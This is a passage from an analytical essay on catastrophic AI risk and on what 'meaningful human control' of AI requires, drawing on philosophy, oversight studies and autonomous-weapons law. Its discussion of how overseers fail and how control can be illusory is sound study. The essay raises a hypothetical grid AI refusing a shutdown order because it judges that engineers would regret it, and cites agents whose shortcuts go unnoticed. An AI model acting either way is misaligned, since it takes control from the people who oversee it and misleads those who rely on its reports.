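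*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) reaches a similar result. In its example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients almost for certain or fund AI safety research that lowers a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research would save 50 lives in expectation, but no possible outcome contains 50 deaths. Curran argues that people who object to adding up small complaints should save the ten patients, whether they take the ex ante or the ex post view.

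Francis disagrees. Suppose 100 Texans face certain death, and 8 million New Yorkers face a one-in-10,000 chance of all dying together. Saving the New Yorkers saves 800 lives in expectation. Francis argues that someone facing a small risk of death has a weak claim to protection, but it is still a claim to be protected from death, so enough such claims can outweigh a few certain deaths, while no number of headaches could. This seems the better view for AI, because otherwise a developer whose product would kill 8,000 people could make it more acceptable by replacing those deaths with a small chance that everyone dies.

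Curran's philanthropist also did nothing to create the danger, whereas a developer adds to it. Endörfer notes that contractualists can object to how someone treats people as well as to the result. For example, aiming a partly loaded revolver at strangers' legs is wrong even if the shooter pays for every injury.

Repetition makes the ex post view stricter again, because the view judges a type of conduct by what can be expected if it is permitted. A principle might permit any release with a risk of catastrophe of up to 2%. After 200 independent releases at that level, the chance that at least one had caused a catastrophe would be about 98%. The harm would be foreseeable under the principle, even though each release would probably be harmless.

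### The cost of waiting

People who die while waiting for a better medicine did not choose the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. He considers only people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

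A simple calculation shows how the acceptable risk can get so high. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 800 if it went well and kill them at once if it went badly. Building it would increase their expected lifespan as long as the chance of success was above 40/800, or 5%, so a risk of killing everyone of just under 95% would be acceptable. Bostrom's more elaborate models include factors such as safety improving over time and extra years mattering less as they accumulate. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says that he would not endorse this focus on existing people all things considered, but regards it as one possible part of a more complex view. Existing people also care about more than how long they live. A parent may refuse a gamble that would lengthen her life on average because it might kill her children.

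Whether a delay is justified depends largely on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much safer waiting would make it. About 60 million people die each year, and a 2% risk of death for 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a delay that removed the risk would reduce expected deaths as long as it lasted less than about two years and eight months. If superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, the limit would be almost 27 years. If waiting made the technology no safer, even a month's delay would increase expected deaths.

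Ex post contractualists can take these deaths into account. Endörfer discusses ambulances, which may break traffic rules even though they will occasionally kill someone, because more people would die if ambulances had to wait at red lights. An ambulance may not run a red light to deliver medicine for a cold. By this reasoning, preventing a greater number of deaths could justify a lethal AI risk, but faster paperwork or answers to humanity's greatest questions could not.

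Aaronson warns that refusing a technology can do harm. He argues that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who were sure they were saving the world, made countries burn more fossil fuel. He also asks who gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press or electric power, and by what right anyone would now take language models away. The nuclear example supports his warning, but the printing press is a weaker comparison because nobody had reason to fear that it might kill everyone on Earth.

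In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with surgery leaves out the important fact that patients can refuse an operation. Superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had not agreed to it.

People who want AI built quickly can reply that a ban would overrule those willing to take the risk. This is a fair objection to a government ban on AI research, because the ban takes away a chance of treatment that others would have provided. It has less force against a company that declines to build something, because the company leaves people's prospects as they were. Even a government ban is easier to justify than an ordinary restriction on treatment if the treatment might kill people who never agreed to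 it. Voters could also lift the ban next year, although that would be too late for patients who had died in the meantime.

Someone who expects to gain a great deal is poorly placed to judge this gamble for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it calls such estimates very speculative. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. It also concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a developer who makes a dangerous system somewhat safer may find the remaining risk acceptable and release it when he would otherwise have held it back.

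## What would "under control" have to mean?

A developer who releases an AI system that still carries some risk usually says that people can step in if it misbehaves. This lowers the risk only if stepping in would work. People who call an AI system "under control" may mean that somebody is present while it runs, that somebody can stop it, or that it follows instructions. They may also mean that it responds to human reasons and that a person who understands it is accountable for what it does. A system can meet any one of these standards and still do serious harm.

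### Somebody is there

Suppose the grid AI cannot cut off any district until an engineer approves. During a bad shortage it sends her a new list of districts to cut off every minute, and she approves 480 lists in an eight-hour shift. If she can't tell a good list from a bad one, her approval does little except give people someone to blame. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that a person who is present may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process, or may know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on.

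Police in Durham, England, began using a program in 2017 that rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that officers frequently followed the program's recommendation, which raised the concern that it was making the decisions in practice. Frequent agreement doesn't prove this, since officers would also agree often with a program that was usually right. One would have to know what officers did when the program was wrong.

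### Somebody can stop it

A stop switch gives a person some power over the result, but it has only two settings. An engineer who can only disconnect the grid AI must either accept a bad decision or run the whole grid by hand, probably when that is hardest. If a manual takeover would black out the capital for an hour, she has good reason to tolerate many smaller errors. The switch therefore protects people much better from severe failures than from a steady series of minor ones.

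People may also fail to use an override they have. Boeing assumed that an automatic system on its 737 MAX would adjust the stabiliser while the pilots dealt with anything unusual. The system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with limited information and inadequate training hesitated or struggled to override it. EDPS counts this failure of coordination among the causes of two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

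### It does what people tell it

An obedient system needs less watching, which is attractive when events move too fast for people, but its instructions will leave things out. Suppose the grid company tells the AI to disconnect as few customers as possible in a shortage. A hospital with a single meter counts as one customer and uses as much power as hundreds of homes, so the AI, following the instruction exactly, cuts off the hospital first. The company can add an exception for hospitals, and another next winter for patients on dialysis at home, but it can only add exceptions for cases someone has thought of.

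It isn't obvious that people want obedience. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a passenger who orders a driverless car to run over his neighbour's flower bed. It seems right for the car to refuse. Another passenger, a gambling addict, wants to go to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. His decision is surely worse, yet it would be hard to accept a car that refused to take an adult where he wanted to go. So neither a car that always obeyed nor one that obeyed only wise instructions would get both cases right.

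### It responds to reasons, and somebody answers for it

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, wanted a standard of human control that merely pressing a button would not meet. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. Writing for that group, Roff and Moyes (2021) describe the concept as "a space for discussion and negotiation". This openness made the phrase easier for diplomats to endorse, but it also meant that engineers could not design anything to meet it.

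Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define human control, and they began with the free will debate about how a person can control his actions if everything he does has causes. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answer that he needs "guidance control". One of its two conditions is that the process producing his action must be moderately responsive to reasons. If he had a strong reason to act differently, he would recognise it and act on it in a fairly wide range of circumstances. A man with severe agoraphobia lacks this kind of control, because he may see that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street and still find it extremely difficult to leave the house.

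The process must also be the person's own. He must have taken responsibility for it, which involves seeing that his choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame him for them. A brainwashed man may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. A man who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the toss his own method, so he is responsible for the result.

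Fischer and Ravizza meant their conditions for processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend them to people who act through machines. If a commander attacks with an autonomous weapon, the process that leads to the attack includes the weapon, the interface, the crew and the rules they follow.

Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the *tracking* condition, a term they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, you are watching Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. You go to make coffee, and when you return you see him serve for the match and switch off, sure that he is champion. While you were away, rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumed and he did win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know, because you would have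 believed the same thing if he had lost.

A system under meaningful human control has to pass a similar test twice:

1. If the relevant facts were different, the system would register the difference.
2. If that difference gave the relevant people a moral reason to act differently, the system would act differently.

So a weapon must detect children at the target when they are there, must not report them when they aren't, and must hold fire if their presence gives the commander a reason to. A good record in ordinary conditions doesn't show that a system can do this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The grid AI might similarly spare hospitals only because it had learned to protect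 districts that use a lot of power at night. A hospital that installed batteries for the night would then lose its protection.

Ownership becomes the *tracing* condition. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing he would drive. Similarly, an operator may be helpless when a system fails, but the failure may trace back to someone who designed or deployed it. At least one such person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

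A rule that names a responsible commander does not satisfy this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before launching an autonomous weapon. Among other things, she would have to assess whether it can obey the law on that particular battlefield, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They also describe how responsibility can disappear without anyone acting in bad faith. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, so no single person meets both halves of the condition.

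Human control most obviously falls short when the person in control has bad aims. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, and the attack traces back to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this weapon is under meaningful human control, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Meeting their standard is therefore not enough to make a use of AI acceptable, and neither is a vote.

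### A thermostat and a sick visitor

Wood (2026) thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines a smart thermostat that senses how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools his office, although a colleague is coming whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat can't respond to this reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says he still controls it and has simply forgotten to allow for his visitor. Likewise, a man who fires a gun blindly into the air is grossly negligent, but he still controls the gun, even though he doesn't control where the bullets land.

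Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer part of this, because they don't require a system to track every moral reason and they count its users and surroundings as part of the process. Still, the thermostat example shows that "control" can mean two things. Wood can be blamed for the colleague's illness because he chose the setting and could have foreseen the result. The colleague is more likely to ask whether anybody can warm the room up now. Wood even supposes that he can change the setting only early in the morning, so he would be answerable all afternoon but unable to help. Their theory grew out of work on moral responsibility, and it answers the question of blame better than the colleague's question. For powerful AI, the colleague's question seems more urgent, since finding the right person to blame does not restore anyone's ability to change what the system does.

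Wood proposes that people can exercise control beforehand, by limiting what a system may do. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or large farm machines. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it out only at night, when the farmers are at home. He thinks that requiring a human decision in every attack would be a "ban in disguise", and would also rule out missile defences that have to react faster than people can. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a driverless car that can't cope with cyclists may remain under control if it has its own lane.

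This is persuasive for a weapon that flies for an hour over a few miles. But Wood himself says that responsible use will require narrow limits on place and time, and he excludes systems that keep learning after deployment. The grid AI runs in every district all year, so the company can't limit it to a time and place with no hospitals nearby.

Other critics think that the phrase leaves too many choices unstated. Liu and Xu report that the philosopher Robbins examines it word by word to show its different meanings. One can ask, for example, which humans should have control, and over what. An engineer who is allowed to reject any list of districts still has no say over the data the AI learned from, or over whether an AI should choose districts at all.

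Kozlovski objects that reasons often fail to settle what to do. Someone choosing between a career as a lawyer or a clarinettist may find that neither is better, without thinking them exactly equal. If the grid AI has to cut off either a care home or a water pumping station, the reasons may also leave both options open. A system that tracked every relevant reason would then have to choose on some other basis, and nobody could tell the care home why it was the one cut off. Parliament could reduce this problem by fixing a rota in advance, so that somebody had made the choice.

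He also reports a troubling case from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who have developed the theory further. Lucy takes manual control of her driverless car. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes control back, because her wish to drive isn't allowed to override her more basic reason to stay safe. The car is tracking her reasons even though she can't steer it. That may be right for a car, but suppose the grid AI refused an order to shut down because it calculated, correctly, that the engineers would regret it. It would be responding to their reasons while overriding their control. So even if a system responds to people's reasons, they still need to be able to stop it, especially while they have no reliable way of checking its calculations.

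### Following one fault to the end

One can work out what effective control takes by following a single fault. On a January evening a broken sensor reports that a power line is overloaded, and the AI starts cutting off districts for no good reason. If the engineers are to put this right, seven things have to hold:

1. They know what the AI is doing. A screen that showed only total demand would not tell them which districts had lost power.
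2. They understand that it is a mistake, although the cuts would look the same if the line really were overloaded.
3. They have time. If the cuts spread across the country in 40 seconds and checking the line takes five minutes, they will find the fault too late.
4. They have the authority to overrule the AI without first asking a manager or the company that built it.
5. They are willing to use that authority. An engineer who would lose her job over a mistaken override, but not over a mistake by the AI, has a reason to do nothing.
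6. The means work, so that the command to restore power actually reaches the substations.
7. The grid ends up in a state from which people can recover it, with crews who can run it by hand and enough power left to restart the stations.

Official and campaigning lists include many of these requirements. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* summarises what Roff and Moyes consider essential: reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, the chance to intervene in time, and accountability. Willingness and recovery are easier to overlook, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include willingness because they want people to be both motivated and able to prevent harm.

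People can have knowledge of a system without authority over it, as happened with British exam grades in 2020. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Operators who do have such power may not use it because they fear the consequences if the system later proves to have been right.

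Because every step has to succeed, a chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. Suppose that correcting a fault takes only four steps (noticing it, understanding it, deciding in time and carrying out the decision) and that each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561

or about 66%. Out of 1,000 faults, about 344 would go uncorrected. With seven steps at 90% the figure would be about 522. To correct 99% of faults in four steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

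Real steps are rarely independent. If every step failed on the same 100 difficult faults, only those 100 out of 1,000 would go uncorrected, and if each of the four steps failed on a different 100, the total would be 400. A fault that is hard to notice is often hard to understand too, so the real number may well be below the 344 expected from independent steps. But the faults that get through would tend to be the strange ones, which may be the most severe. A safety case for the grid would need the actual percentages, which can only come from experiments on real overseers.

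### Control by whom?

The engineers may be able to stop the AI tonight, but the company that built it can change its behaviour tomorrow with a software update. If the company can also lock the engineers out, only the company has control. Even a developer with no access to a system may have shaped its behaviour through training, as the dispute over Claude showed.

A government can have legal power over the grid AI but very little practical control. Parliament can repeal the act at any time, but if nobody in the ministry can read the system's logs, it won't know when to do so. Rost requires that identifiable human institutions have the authority to override a governing AI, and that they have the abilities needed to use it. A parliament that relied on the company's staff to tell it whether the AI was failing would meet only the first requirement.

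Control by the government is also not the same as control by the public. A minister who owned the company and appointed the engineers could direct the AI in every detail while keeping its failure rate secret from voters. Voters may also be able to dismiss the government at the next election even though nobody in the country can correct the AI before then.

These kinds of control also work at different speeds. An operator can act in seconds, a company perhaps in days, a parliament in months and an electorate in years. Only the operator has any chance of stopping power cuts that spread in 40 seconds. But if the AI gradually began cutting power to one region more than the others, the engineers on a single shift would probably not notice, but a regulator or a newspaper with three years of figures might. Saying that "humans" control the grid doesn't show which of these faults anybody could correct.

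### Is a controllable system a weaker one?

Armed forces have an obvious reason to resist all this. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* argues that promises of predictable military AI rarely acknowledge that predictability makes it less useful. An AI system that people can predict will be less powerful than one that invents tactics no human would think of, and an algorithm that has to check everything with a human can't decide at "machine speed". The article adds that a pilot has less meaningful control over ten autonomous drones than over one.

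The claim about speed is plainly right where people must approve each action. If the grid AI makes 2,000 adjustments an hour and an engineer needs 30 seconds to check one, the company would need about 17 engineers checking without a break to keep up, and it might as well have them run the grid themselves.

The claim about prediction is less convincing, because people can rule out some actions without being able to predict which one a system will take. Nobody can reliably predict the next move of a chess program much stronger than they are, but a properly built program will make only legal moves. The grid company could let the AI choose its own adjustments and use separate equipment to stop it from cutting off hospitals or leaving any district without power for more than two hours. On the rare night when the best plan needed a third hour, the company would have to use a worse one, but it would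 keep most of the AI's benefit.

Such limits work when people can state the harm in advance and a machine can measure it, as with hours of blackout. Nobody knows how to write an equally clear limit against misleading a minister or escalating a war. *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* is therefore most persuasive about open-ended tasks such as military strategy. In those tasks, people would want the AI for its surprising ideas but would also find it hardest to say in advance which ideas to forbid.

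### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

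These rules touch on most of the conditions of effective control, but they mostly leave implicit that an overseer needs enough time to act. An overseer who knows she may trust the machine too much can also still be afraid to overrule it. And halting the AI safely may still leave the people who depend on it unsafe, for example when engineers are out of practice at running the grid by hand.

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the electricity supply, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. The Act doesn't cover systems solely for military use.

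States discuss human control of weapons mainly through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its members have agreed that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained", but Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the consensus stops there. According to Project Ploughshares, the United States and some other influential countries feared that the phrase "meaningful human control" could invite scrutiny of their existing military arrangements. By 2025 the convention's expert group had replaced that phrase with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks the idea survives, since the group's draft still required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it.

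The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report contains elements for a possible international instrument but leaves its legal form open, as Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) explains. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on the member states to spend a year negotiating a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

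The states met in Geneva from November 16 to 21. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. Citing The Guardian and the Associated Press, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules either. The states agreed to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028, without promising that it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant step but admitted that it fell short of what the secretary-general had hoped for. The existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty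 specifies how much human control such a weapon needs.

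## Do people who believe they are in control really have it?

If somebody secretly disconnected the grid's stop switch, the engineers would feel as much in control as before. Ministers would still say that people could stop the AI, and the public would probably still believe them. If feeling in control is enough to make people accept a system, their acceptance is poor evidence that anybody controls it.

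In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer used the phrase for an expectation of personal success higher than the real odds justify. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe her best-known experiment, in which 53 office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. 27 of them chose their own ticket and 26 were handed one. The prize was the $53 collected, so each ticket was worth $1 on average. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The people who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

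In another of Langer's experiments, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days and others learned them all at once. Everyone could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

These results may not show that people thought choosing improved their odds. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that a person might ask more for a ticket because she likes the player on it, or because she would hate to sell it and then see it win. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choosing makes people feel likelier to win. In one, people either picked three numbers from one to six or had a computer pick for them, then rated their chances on a nine-point scale. The averages were 5.49 and 5.45, respectively. In another,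 people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

Klusowski and colleagues found that in the few cases where choosers did feel luckier, the belief came before the choice. Someone who wrongly thinks the middle ticket of three is lucky will take it if she can, but a random draw will usually give her another. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing itself changes very little, but still think it is one of many things that can strengthen an almost magical belief that a game involves more than chance.

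A medical experiment they also describe is better evidence that belief in control matters by itself. Patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can make them extremely anxious. Some were told they could lower the carbon dioxide level with a dial. The dial did nothing, but these patients panicked less. A stop switch that did nothing might similarly calm a worried country without making it any safer.

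People can also acquire a false sense of control through experience. According to Clark and Wohl, this tends to happen when people act often and things often go well. For example, an engineer who approves hundreds of the grid AI's lists on every shift while the power stays on may credit her approvals with a result that the AI would have produced without her.

### Accepting a system because a person is involved

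*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied how control affects people's willingness to use an algorithm. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could rely on their own or on those of an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. They were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast better as a result. But the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to their willingness. A developer could therefore win much of the available acceptance by giving people very little control.

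Public opinion on military AI also seems to depend partly on whether a person is involved. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three of the uses were lethal, and in all nine countries support for them fell as the AI did more by itself. The average ratings in four of the countries were:

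| Use of AI | UK | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during a battle | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

The fully automatic system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of human control, because the three uses differ in other ways. For example, identifying a target for a future strike is very different from destroying it. Control also wasn't the only thing that mattered to respondents, since the best predictor of support across the six uses was whether they thought AI was good for society in general.

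The questions also left out what the humans involved would be able to do. Someone who approved of AI that suggests attacks could not know whether the officer receiving a suggestion would have ten minutes or ten seconds to consider it. An army could presumably gain the extra support by promising that a human would decide, even if that person almost always accepted the AI's suggestions.

### Teachers who let a wrong grade stand

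Researchers can plant mistakes to test whether overseers catch them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers right, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw work with only one right, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then graded the work.

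When the original grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were still off by an average of about 1.4 points if the original was labeled as a colleague's, and about 1.6 points if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, making the remaining error 22% larger under the AI label. When the original grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

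The label matters less than how much of the error remained under either label. The original grade was three points too low or too high, and the teachers removed only about half of the error when the grade was too low and even less when it was too high. They did badly even though they had a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong, which should have made the task easy. Real grading is more ambiguous, and Goulas and colleagues say this could make teachers either rely more on the AI or judge more independently. Teachers might also take more care when a real pupil's future is at stake.

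The teachers did not defer because they were enthusiastic about AI. Their average willingness to let it grade was about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. This explanation is plausible but shaky, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when it was harsh, and the researchers asked them about the grader's ability only after they had given their own grades.

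### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that giving overseers more time may not be enough. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw the answer given by GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

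The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. After research that would have taken each person about 16 hours in total, participants got 73% or 74% right, depending on their group. They could have done about as well by accepting every answer the model gave. One group also received the model's suggestions on what to look up, but these didn't help. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions the model got wrong and thought that only 39% of those suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

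The research also made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. These participants did look for mistakes, which someone with automation bias may never do.

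The freelancers' research had some value, because their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right. They were also laypeople facing specialist questions, so an electrical engineer checking a grid AI might do much better. But a minister deciding whether to renew the grid AI's licence is more like the freelancers than the engineer. She may spend a week reading about the system and end up more certain but no better at telling whether it works.

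### When a human check improves the result

An overseer does harm as well as good, since she will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose each decision has two options, so overruling a wrong one corrects it. Let p be the share of the AI's decisions that are right, c the share of its mistakes that she catches, and f the share of its right decisions that she wrongly overrules. After her check, the share of right decisions is

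p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

A person who reviews a model's answers improves on its accuracy only if the mistakes she corrects outnumber the right answers she rejects. The model in the freelancers' study got 36 of 48 questions right. A participant who corrected three of its 12 mistakes but rejected three of its 36 right answers would still have had 36 right.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 990 right. An overseer catches eight of the ten mistakes but also overrules 2% of the right decisions, or about 20. The number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to about 22. Her work is still worthwhile if a missed mistake does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a needless correction. That is easy to believe when the mistake cuts power to a hospital and the needless correction wastes a little electricity.

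Studies of people working with AI fit this reasoning fairly well. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse.

Careful checking may explain less of some human-AI teams' success than it seems to. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that people who answered factual questions correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. They suspect that many participants simply answered when they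 knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy is sensible and works as long as people know things the AI doesn't, but it doesn't protect them from the AI's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

An overseer has an advantage when they have information that the AI lacks. In an experiment with professional radiologists, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that contextual information unavailable to the AI improved the radiologists' performance, while the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is roughly the opposite of the teachers' mistake. They also treated these predictions as independent of their own information. If a doctor and an AI both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their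 agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs would be.

In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that unless such errors can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist using the AI. This suggests that a grid engineer should have her own source of information, such as a repair crew at the power line. If she sees only the sensor readings that misled the AI, they will probably mislead her too.

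### Rare mistakes and rusty skills

An overseer may perform worse as the system gets better. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) is a guide from the research institute Data & Society to supervising AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on a computer. It argues that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. Suppose the grid AI makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 lists. An engineer who approves 480 lists a shift will be given a list with a serious mistake about every 21 shifts. If the company improves the AI until it makes one serious mistake in a million lists, she will be given one about every 2,080 shifts, or roughly once in nine years.

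Over those nine years she may also lose the ability to recognise a bad list. Engineers learn this partly by drawing up lists themselves, which the AI now does for them. New recruits may never have done it. The company could still truthfully say that a qualified engineer approves every decision, because her certificate can remain valid after her skill has declined. She may not notice the decline, because her ordinary work doesn't test that skill.

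This doesn't make the better AI more dangerous overall. Even if the engineer used to catch half of the serious mistakes and now catches none, the public faces one uncorrected mistake in a million lists instead of one in 20,000. But the improvement comes entirely from the AI, so the company should defend the system by citing its failure rate and stop saying the engineer has it under control. The engineer matters most for faults that the failure rate doesn't reveal, such as an attack or a kind of storm the AI has never encountered, and she is now least prepared for these.

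### Who takes the blame

When an overseer fails to stop an accident, people tend to blame her, even if nobody in her position could have stopped it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". The overseer absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

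Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use AI agents. When OpenAI introduced its agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before important actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh object that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. In the computational biology laboratory where they did their fieldwork, an agent sometimes seemed to have completed a task, and only closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used mismatched data. A scientist who published such a result would have to answer for it, even though the agent had made the decisions that spoiled it.

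Blaming the operator also lets people keep believing that the system is under control. If an inquiry into a blackout finds that the engineer should have rejected the list, the obvious remedy is to retrain or replace her. The public may then conclude that control would have worked with a better engineer, even though no engineer could have judged a new list every minute.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make faulty systems seem legitimate. Officials can adopt a system they would otherwise have to reject by saying that a person will correct its mistakes. Suppose a welfare agency will not use any system that leaves more than 20 wrong decisions in every 1,000. It adopts one that makes 100 because it assumes that caseworkers will catch 90 of them. If they catch only 50, the system leaves 50 wrong decisions in every 1,000,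 well over the agency's limit.

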